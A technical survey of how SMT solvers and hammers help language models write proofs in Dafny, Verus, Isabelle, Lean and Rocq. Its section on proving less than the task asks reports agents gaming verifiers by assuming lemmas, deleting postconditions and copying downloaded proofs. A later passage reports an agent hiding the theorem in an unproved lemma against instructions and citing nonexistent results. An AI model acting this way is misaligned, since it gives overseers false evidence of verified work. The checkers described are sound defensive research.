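A verified Dafny or Verus program contains hints but no finished proof, so the solver searches for one again each time someone verifies the program. Renaming a variable, swapping two assertions or adding an unrelated lemma can change the order in which the solver makes guesses and instantiates formulas. A proof that took two seconds may then exceed the time limit. Bakšys and colleagues found that model-written proofs failed after minor changes in the order of assertions or the layout of a calculation. A model may abandon a correct idea after such a failure.

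One remedy is to run the verifier several times. Bakšys and colleagues ran it four times on each empty proof, with a limit of 30 seconds. The command `dafny measure-complexity` also repeats the verification, using different random seeds. A proof that passes every time is less likely to break later.

Developers can also give the solver less to search through by splitting a proof into lemmas and hiding definitions, so that other parts of the program use only the lemmas about those definitions. The verified page table project in VeruSAGE-Bench does this often. Sonnet 4.5 tended to keep looking for the hidden definitions and overlook the lemmas that would have been enough.

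More assertions make each step smaller, but models often add too many. Where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the human developers. In one of its proofs, 16 of 21 lines were unnecessary. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra lines to the model not knowing what the solver can prove unaided.

Storing a complete proof avoids the repeated search. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can re-check a Lean proof from its file alone, while a Verus result is a solver's answer that can't be checked outside Verus. In their tests, Opus 5.5 also proved all 1,007 VeriContest problems in Lean.

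### Errors that don't name the missing fact

If the assertion is missing from `SumSplit`, Dafny reports which postcondition it could not prove. The message doesn't show that two sequences need comparing. It also doesn't show whether the lemma is false or the solver just failed to prove it.

Agents draw wrong conclusions from such failures. GPT-6 Sol gave up on three attempts because it judged the task impossible, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna did so on 17. In all three of Sol's cases and six of Luna's, the same agent solved the task in another attempt. Yang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 on one task and then stopped, explaining that the "SMT solver is not able to connect the facts".

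An agent can find where a proof is missing a fact by adding an assertion halfway through. If the assertion passes but the postcondition still fails, the missing fact lies after the assertion. This takes many verifier runs, and Opus 4.5 made more than 16 per task without helper lemmas.

Counterexamples give the model more information. AxDafny can pass Dafny's counterexamples to the model, and *ExVerus* (2026) uses counterexamples to repair Verus proofs. But when a formula has quantifiers, the solver's counterexample may describe a case that cannot occur. For `SumSplit`, the solver could return one where two identical sequences have different sums, because it never compared the sequences. Breen and colleagues did not measure the separate contributions of the counterexamples and the notes.

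### Proving less than the task asks

A model can also satisfy the verifier without proving the statement. In Dafny, it could write `assume false`, from which everything follows. It could instead mark a lemma with `{:axiom}`, which makes Dafny accept it without proof, or delete a postcondition. Verus has similar constructs.

Agents regularly take shortcuts when writing these proofs. Silva and colleagues ran a separate checker, which agents could also call while working. It rejects a proof if the agent changed the executable code, a precondition or a postcondition, or if the target depends on an assumed result. It flagged shortcuts in 13% of GPT-6 Sol's attempts and 24% of GPT-6 Luna's, and most were lemmas that the agent had stated and assumed without proof. In one case, Luna proved the first of two facts stated in a trusted lemma and deleted the second. After the checker flagged the change,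 Luna restored the lemma and proved both.

Telling the agents that they had taken a shortcut usually led them to a real proof. Sol then solved the task in 67 of its 72 flagged attempts and Luna in 101 of 138. Only three final submissions passed the verifier but failed the checker. In an early trial with internet access, Sol downloaded the original project and copied its proofs in 11 attempts, so the researchers cut off network access.

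A checker can safely allow extra postconditions, which make the statement stronger. An extra precondition makes it weaker, and `requires false` makes any lemma provable. The checker of Bakšys and colleagues therefore requires the original preconditions exactly and allows no change to the postconditions except additions. They also found that weak evaluation scripts in DafnyBench had let altered specifications through, so some published scores may be slightly inflated. AxDafny's first check requires only that every original clause appear somewhere in the new file, so later checks must catch an added precondition. One of these checks uses a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as a definition rewritten to be always true.

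Assumptions in a shared library can be as dangerous as those a model adds. miniF2F-Dafny assumes a logarithm function that is positive exactly when x > 1, negative exactly when 0 < x < 1 and zero exactly when x = 1. At x = 0, no number meets all three conditions, so a proof that mentions the logarithm of 0 could rest on a contradiction. The solver-only score is mostly safe from this, since 142 of the 201 test and validation problems that Dafny solved with empty proofs still verified without the file of definitions. The researchers have also proved 128 of the 160 lemmas that their library originally assumed. Asking the verifier to prove `false` at the end of each accepted proof would catch many such contradictions.

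Even an unaltered specification may leave out something important. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium contest problems on the original tests. None gave a wrong answer, but 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because the specifications did not limit either and partly because code compiled from Dafny to Python can be slow.

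## Do solver calls help models that write proofs in Isabelle, Lean and Rocq?

Dafny and Verus call an SMT solver for every proof. In Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, a solver is an optional tool for closing small goals, because a language model can write out every step for the system to check. In software verification, solver calls helped both small fine-tuned models and a commercial coding agent prove many more theorems in 2026. In mathematics, agents built on strong models have settled open problems without an outside solver, so a solver there probably helps more by saving money than by letting them prove more theorems.

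### How Sledgehammer proves a goal

A hammer sends a proof assistant's goal to automatic provers and returns a proof that the assistant can check. The first and most popular hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) gives a small example of a goal for Sledgehammer, which is to prove that if 4 divides a, then 2 divides a.

1. It selects facts from the library that may help. One filter favours facts that share symbols with the goal, and another learns from the facts that earlier proofs used. A useful fact here is that if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z.
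2. It translates the goal and the selected facts, often hundreds of them, into the input languages of automatic provers.
3. It runs several provers on the negated goal, "4 divides a and 2 does not divide a". They usually include the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 and the first-order provers E, SPASS and Vampire. Since 2 divides 4, the fact above leads to a contradiction.
4. It rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle. It keeps only the facts that the successful prover used and passes them to one of Isabelle's own proof methods, which finds a proof again in steps that Isabelle checks. If this fails, the goal stays open.

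The last step guards against solver bugs, as certificates do for SAT solvers, so a bug in Vampire can waste time but can't get a false theorem into Isabelle.

The outside provers therefore serve mainly to identify the few facts a proof needs. This is valuable because the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's main public collection, holds more than 200,000 theorems. According to *HybridProver* (2025), Sledgehammer is good at short proofs but not at induction.

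### A proof outline with gaps

A hammer becomes more useful when someone cuts the theorem into short steps first. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, illustrate this with the proof that √2 is irrational. The outline, in ordinary notation, is:

- Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are integers with no common factor and b ≠ 0.
- Then 2b² = a².
- So a is even, and a = 2c for some integer c.
- Then b² = 2c².
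- So b is even too, which contradicts the choice of a and b.

Isabelle requires a justification for these lines, so the person writing the proof calls Sledgehammer at each gap and gets back a short command. For "a is even", the command runs Z3 with two library facts, one of which links the parity of a power to the parity of its base. The writer has to know the mathematical argument but not the names of the facts.

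Language models had trouble with those names in 2022. Jiang and colleagues found that only 1.9% of their model's steps that cited library facts moved a proof forward, compared with 28.2% of the steps that cited none. Their system, Thor, uses Sledgehammer for the steps that need library facts. They ran Sledgehammer on the intermediate goals in the training proofs and, wherever it succeeded, replaced the human step with a marker meaning "call Sledgehammer". A model with 700 million parameters then learned from these proofs when to write the marker. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved.

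| Method | 3,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs | 244 miniF2F competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7 | 10.4 |
| Language model alone | 39.0 | 24.2 |
| Proved by at least one of the two | 48.8 | 27.5 |
| Thor | 57.0 | 29.9 |

Thor beat the portfolio baseline in the third row by 8.2 points on the archive. The theorems that made up this gap needed both the model and Sledgehammer in the same proof. One of them states that deleting the largest element of a certain kind of tree reduces its size by one. The model chose the induction and simplified the cases, and Sledgehammer proved one that remained. On miniF2F, Thor led the portfolio by only six problems, which could be chance. Competition problems use fewer library facts, so a hammer helps less with them.

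*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* gave the model more of the work. The system starts from an informal proof, has a model turn it into an Isabelle outline, and leaves every gap to Sledgehammer and a few ordinary tactics. That automation solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems by itself and 39.3% with outlines based on human-written proofs. The gain shows how much the outlines help the automation, but not how much the automation helps the model, because an outline with open gaps proves nothing.

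Later systems kept the outline but made better use of failed proofs. ProofAug, a 2025 system for Isabelle, has a model write a complete proof, then looks for the smallest part that fails and tries automatic tools on it. If the tools fail, it deletes that part's inner steps and tries the tools on the larger step around it. With a model of 7 billion parameters and up to 2,100 model queries per problem, ProofAug solved 61.9% of miniF2F.

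DSP+, a 2025 revival of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* for Lean, reached 80.7% without training a new model. A reasoning model drafts the proof and another model writes the outline. Lean's search tactic Aesop and a model trained to predict single proof steps then fill the gaps together, whereas the original method filled them with automatic search alone.

LIPS (2025), a prover for olympiad inequalities, instead divides the work by type of step. A scaling step replaces part of the inequality with a known bound. For example, to prove a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, LIPS can replace ab with (a² + b²)/2, which is at least as large, and do the same for bc and ca. The two sides are then equal. A list of known bounds can be applied to a given goal in only a limited number of ways, so ordinary code can try them. LIPS uses a language model to rewrite expressions into more useful forms, because the number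 of possible rewrites has no such limit.

Scaling can turn a true goal into a false one. For example, replacing ab with the looser bound a² + b² leaves c² ≥ bc + ca, which fails when all three numbers are 1. Symbolic tools can detect such false goals and discard them before the model tries to prove them.

### Helping the hammer choose its facts

A model can also improve a hammer by choosing the facts it uses. *Magnushammer* (2023) used a transformer for this and proved 59.5% of the theorems in the archive benchmark, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. Jiang and colleagues had measured 25.7% for Sledgehammer on the same benchmark a year earlier. The hammer's score evidently depends heavily on its configuration, so a gain over a weakly configured hammer is weak evidence of a model's value.

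A general language model can give Sledgehammer hints about which facts to use. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) describes a simplified proof language in which the model may end a step with a list of facts to prefer and a list of facts to avoid. Sledgehammer treats both lists as suggestions, so it ignores any fact the model invents. In an ordinary Isabelle command, an invented fact would make the step fail.

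Calling a hammer inside a model's loop also causes practical problems. In *Towards Automating Blockchain Consensus Verification with IsabeLLM* (2026), the model often went back to its own faulty version of a step that Sledgehammer had already repaired, so the system called Sledgehammer on that step again. Several wrong steps in a row led to back-to-back calls that used a lot of memory. Storing the repaired steps and reinserting them automatically would avoid many of these calls.

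### Solver-backed tools in Lean

Lean had no general hammer for years, partly because its logic is harder to translate. In Lean, a type can depend on a value, such as the type of lists of length n, which first-order provers don't support. Lean also allows empty types. Most automatic provers assume that at least one object exists, so from "every x has property P" they conclude that some x has it. This inference fails if the type of x is empty, because the first statement is then true and the second is false.

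Several tools now work around these difficulties. The tactic `lean-smt` sends a goal to cvc5 and rebuilds the solver's proof in Lean. `bv_decide` handles goals about fixed-width machine integers by translating them into formulas over single bits, calling a SAT solver and checking the certificate with a verified checker. `grind` does SMT-style reasoning inside Lean, without an outside solver. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) introduced LeanHammer, which combines a neural network that selects facts with automatic proof search.

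In the largest test of such tools, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026, *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*) connected the prover Vampire to Lean and ran it on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Their hammer first tries a translation that keeps functions as objects, which retains more of Lean's meaning. It then spends most of the remaining time on a first-order translation, for which Vampire's search is faster and more mature. If the hammer can't show that a type has any members, it assumes the type does and continues. If the finished proof relies on that assumption, the hammer must prove the empty-type case separately.

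One example is a theorem about groups, which are sets with an invertible multiplication. If every square commutes with every element, then so does every product of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. A person has to notice that this product equals a²(a⁻¹b)²(b⁻¹)², a product of three squares, while the hammer proves the theorem with one word, `vampire`.

Within 10 seconds per theorem, the hammer proved 96,289 theorems, or 49%. Five other tools, including `grind` and Aesop, together proved 103,696. Adding the hammer raised that total by 21,158, or 20%.

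Bodingbauer and Kovács gave every tool the facts that the original human proof had used, so the test measures how well the tools search once they have the right facts, not how well they find them. No language model took part, so the test doesn't measure how many of the 21,158 theorems a model would have proved unaided. The result does suggest that a model that remembers which facts matter could usefully name them and leave the detailed argument to the hammer, which would need a few seconds of processor time.

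### Proofs about an operating-system kernel

Software verification is a harder test for models because the proofs depend on thousands of lemmas and special tactics that few other projects use. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C. Its Isabelle proof took about 20 person-years and has more than 100,000 lines.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on 181,887 steps from seL4's proofs. In each round, the system picks up to five of the most promising unfinished proofs, and the model generates 128 candidate next steps for each. Isabelle runs the candidates. When it rejects one, a program tries to repair it by changing the tactic or replacing an invented lemma name with the most similar real ones. The system ranks the results by the probability the model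 gave to the steps. Calling Sledgehammer at every step would take too long, so the system calls it only after the search has failed, on the 16 best unfinished proofs.

| Method | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's ordinary automatic tactics | 164 | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuned model that writes whole proofs (FVEL) | 219 | 7.8% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 1,124 | 40.3% |
| Search and Sledgehammer, model with 1.7 billion parameters | 1,965 | 70.4% |
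| Search and Sledgehammer, model with 7 billion parameters | 2,167 | 77.6% |

The paper lists 692 failures elsewhere, which doesn't quite match its other counts and would make the best share 75.8%. The system also had more time than the other methods. He et al. state a two-hour limit for every method, but report that only 80.8% of the successful proofs finished within it. At that limit, the larger model would have proved about 1,750 theorems, still over 600 more than Sledgehammer.

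Most of the theorems the system proved didn't need Sledgehammer. With search but no Sledgehammer, the larger model proved 59.8% and the smaller one 57.1%. If those figures cover the same theorems as the table, Sledgehammer added about 18 points to the first and 13 to the second. Unlike Jiang and colleagues in their work on Thor, He and colleagues don't report how many theorems at least one of the two methods proved when search and Sledgehammer ran separately. Some of the 18 points may therefore be theorems that Sledgehammer could have proved from the original statement.

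They also tested the system with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model with no special training on seL4, adding one component at a time and using 200 random theorems.

| Components | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| With search | 12.5% |
| With search and retrieval of similar steps and lemmas | 33.0% |
| With search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small trained model with search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

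Sledgehammer added 19 points to DeepSeek's score. But Sledgehammer alone proves about 40% of seL4's theorems, so without training on seL4's own proofs, the full system is only about 12 points better than Sledgehammer. Such training mattered more than the size of the model. There is little evidence on stronger models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove one example theorem, even after several rounds of error messages, but they could not search the project.

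On the validation theorems that the larger model failed to prove, Isabelle rejected 5.4 million steps, and 61% of those errors were references to lemmas, tactics or constants that don't exist. Sledgehammer still helps because it picks facts from the library, so it can't produce these errors.

In one successful proof, that a relation between access rights is symmetric, the model proposed splitting the proof by the type of one of the rights, and Sledgehammer proved the remaining cases with one-line commands. The model generated all 29 steps of another proof, about the handling of memory faults. The human version of that proof is a single command that uses several specialised lemmas. For theorems whose human proof has more than 10 lines, the success rate was only about 20%.

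The system also uses a SAT solver to stop searching branches that can't succeed. Isabelle's Nitpick translates a goal into a SAT problem about small finite cases and looks for a counterexample, while QuickCheck tests random values. In the search for a proof about integer overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to a goal that the system had already seen, and the counterexample tools ruled out 52.3% of the rest, which left roughly a quarter to explore. The filter saves time, but He and colleagues found that it didn't directly raise the overall success rate.

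### Tactics that a model mines in advance

All these systems run the model whenever someone wants a proof. LLM2Ltac, presented in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (Fang, Yao and Xiong, 2026), uses a model only beforehand, to read existing Rocq proofs and write general tactics. The tactics then run with CoqHammer, Rocq's hammer, on an ordinary processor, so a company that isn't allowed to send its code to an outside service could use them.

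For each proof, the model explains what every step does, describes in English a strategy that might work elsewhere, and writes that strategy as a tactic. One strategy, derived from a short proof about binary numbers, applies to goals about all numbers, lists or other recursive data. It starts an induction, simplifies, and closes the cases that have become plain equalities. Hammers are weak at induction, so a tactic like this one complements them.

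Most of the tactics were useless, and Fang and colleagues kept only 2,025. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 35,408 tactics from 11,725 theorems in Rocq's standard library, and 13,174 of the tactics compiled after up to three repairs. The researchers then inserted each of these at 93,424 places in proofs from an unrelated project. They kept tactics that changed the goal at 10% or more of the places, but dropped those that changed it at every place, because a tactic that works everywhere usually just gives an existing term a new name.

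To prove a new theorem, the system calls CoqHammer first. If that fails, it finds the 20 library theorems whose wording is most similar, applies the tactics from their proofs, and calls CoqHammer on the resulting goals. It repeats this until every goal in some branch is closed or time runs out.

On 6,199 theorems from four projects, including the verified C compiler CompCert, CoqHammer proved 1,592 by itself and 1,972 (24% more) with the mined tactics. The time limits favour the second figure, because CoqHammer has 20 seconds per call and the search can call it many times within 600 seconds. A fairer control is the same search with tactics that had not been tested for generality, which proved 1,708. On this evidence, good tactics account for 264 of the 380 extra theorems, and some of the other 116 may come from the additional hammer calls.

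GPT-5.2 produced 5,766 tactics that passed the filter, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek, but they led to 1,950 proofs, no more than DeepSeek's did. Fang and colleagues think the larger pool made it harder to retrieve the right tactic in time. Mining with DeepSeek cost $109 in total, and the cost doesn't recur with each proof.

Fang and colleagues also tested how a hammer affects a current coding agent's performance. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 minutes to prove each of 200 theorems from the same projects. When the agent had a hammer, they told it to try the hammer first and write its own proof only if that failed.

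| Set-up | Theorems proved, out of 200 | Tokens used | Tokens per theorem proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 71 | 59.9 million | 844,000 |
| With CoqHammer | 101 | 38.3 million | 380,000 |
| With CoqHammer and mined tactics | 111 | 34.3 million | 309,000 |

With CoqHammer, the agent proved 30 more theorems and used 36% fewer tokens. This is the clearest sign that solvers can still help a capable model prove more theorems. The mined tactics added another 10 theorems, which could be chance in a sample of this size. On 200 theorems drawn in the same way, CoqHammer with the mined tactics proved 85 without any agent, more than Claude Code proved without a hammer.

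The 10-minute limit probably favors the hammer, because an agent may spend several minutes reading a project and correcting syntax errors, while a hammer call ends within seconds. With an hour per theorem, the agent might have proved some of the 30 theorems by itself, and the hammer's benefit would then be lower cost.

### Provers that rely mainly on the model

The strongest evidence that a model can do without an outside solver comes from open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 Lean statements of unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and others. It settled nine, including two open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences.

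The agent still fills gaps in an outline, but with another learned system instead of the hammer used for Isabelle outlines. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean file with unproved lemmas, and AlphaProof, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, tries to prove or disprove each one. In one run, AlphaProof proved three of four lemmas. Gemini split the fourth into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved all six lemmas in the new outline.

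On problems the agent didn't solve with the outline method, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, even when its instructions forbade this. It also left gaps that it described as known results from the literature, and some of those results did not exist. No gap-filler, whether a solver or a trained prover, can fix such an outline.

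Tsoukalas and colleagues then removed AlphaProof and the machinery that compares and recombines earlier attempts. The resulting basic agent could only edit the file and read Lean's error messages, yet it solved all nine problems. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the harder problems and about half as much on most of the others. It solved none of the problems when smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

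The researchers chose the nine problems because the full agent had already solved them, so the basic agent's score on the other 344 is unknown. Every agent could also use Lean's built-in automatic tactics, such as `grind`, in its proofs. The experiment shows that these results didn't require a hammer or a separate solver, but it doesn't measure how much the built-in tactics contributed.

Solver calls can add little on competition benchmarks because recent systems already solve nearly all the problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, without special training. The service proved 670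 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of earlier Putnam problems, and 850 of 866 program-verification tasks.

On such problems, the remaining question is whether solver calls save time and tokens. In *Eureka*, the model's writing took 86% of the running time, while Lean's checking, including any automatic tactics in the proofs, took 9%. A hammer call that closes a goal in 10 seconds saves time if it replaces even one round of writing and repair. A call that fails after 10 seconds loses only that time, and a system can run it while the model works on something else. The savings would probably be largest for proofs with many routine steps that depend on obscure library facts, as in the Rocq projects, where tokens per proved theorem fell by more than half.

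In large verification projects, solver calls have increased the number of theorems proved as well as reducing cost. Claude Code proved 30 more theorems out of 200 with them, and DeepSeek's success rate on seL4 rose by 19 percentage points. Both tests limited time or search and used models that newer ones have since overtaken. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the same theorems with and without a hammer, with enough time to finish in both cases. The Erdős results suggest that such a test would show a smaller gap in theorems proved, at least in mathematics. This may not hold for kernel proofs, which are hard partly because they depend on a library of project-specific lemmas that a hammer can search directly but a model has to read.
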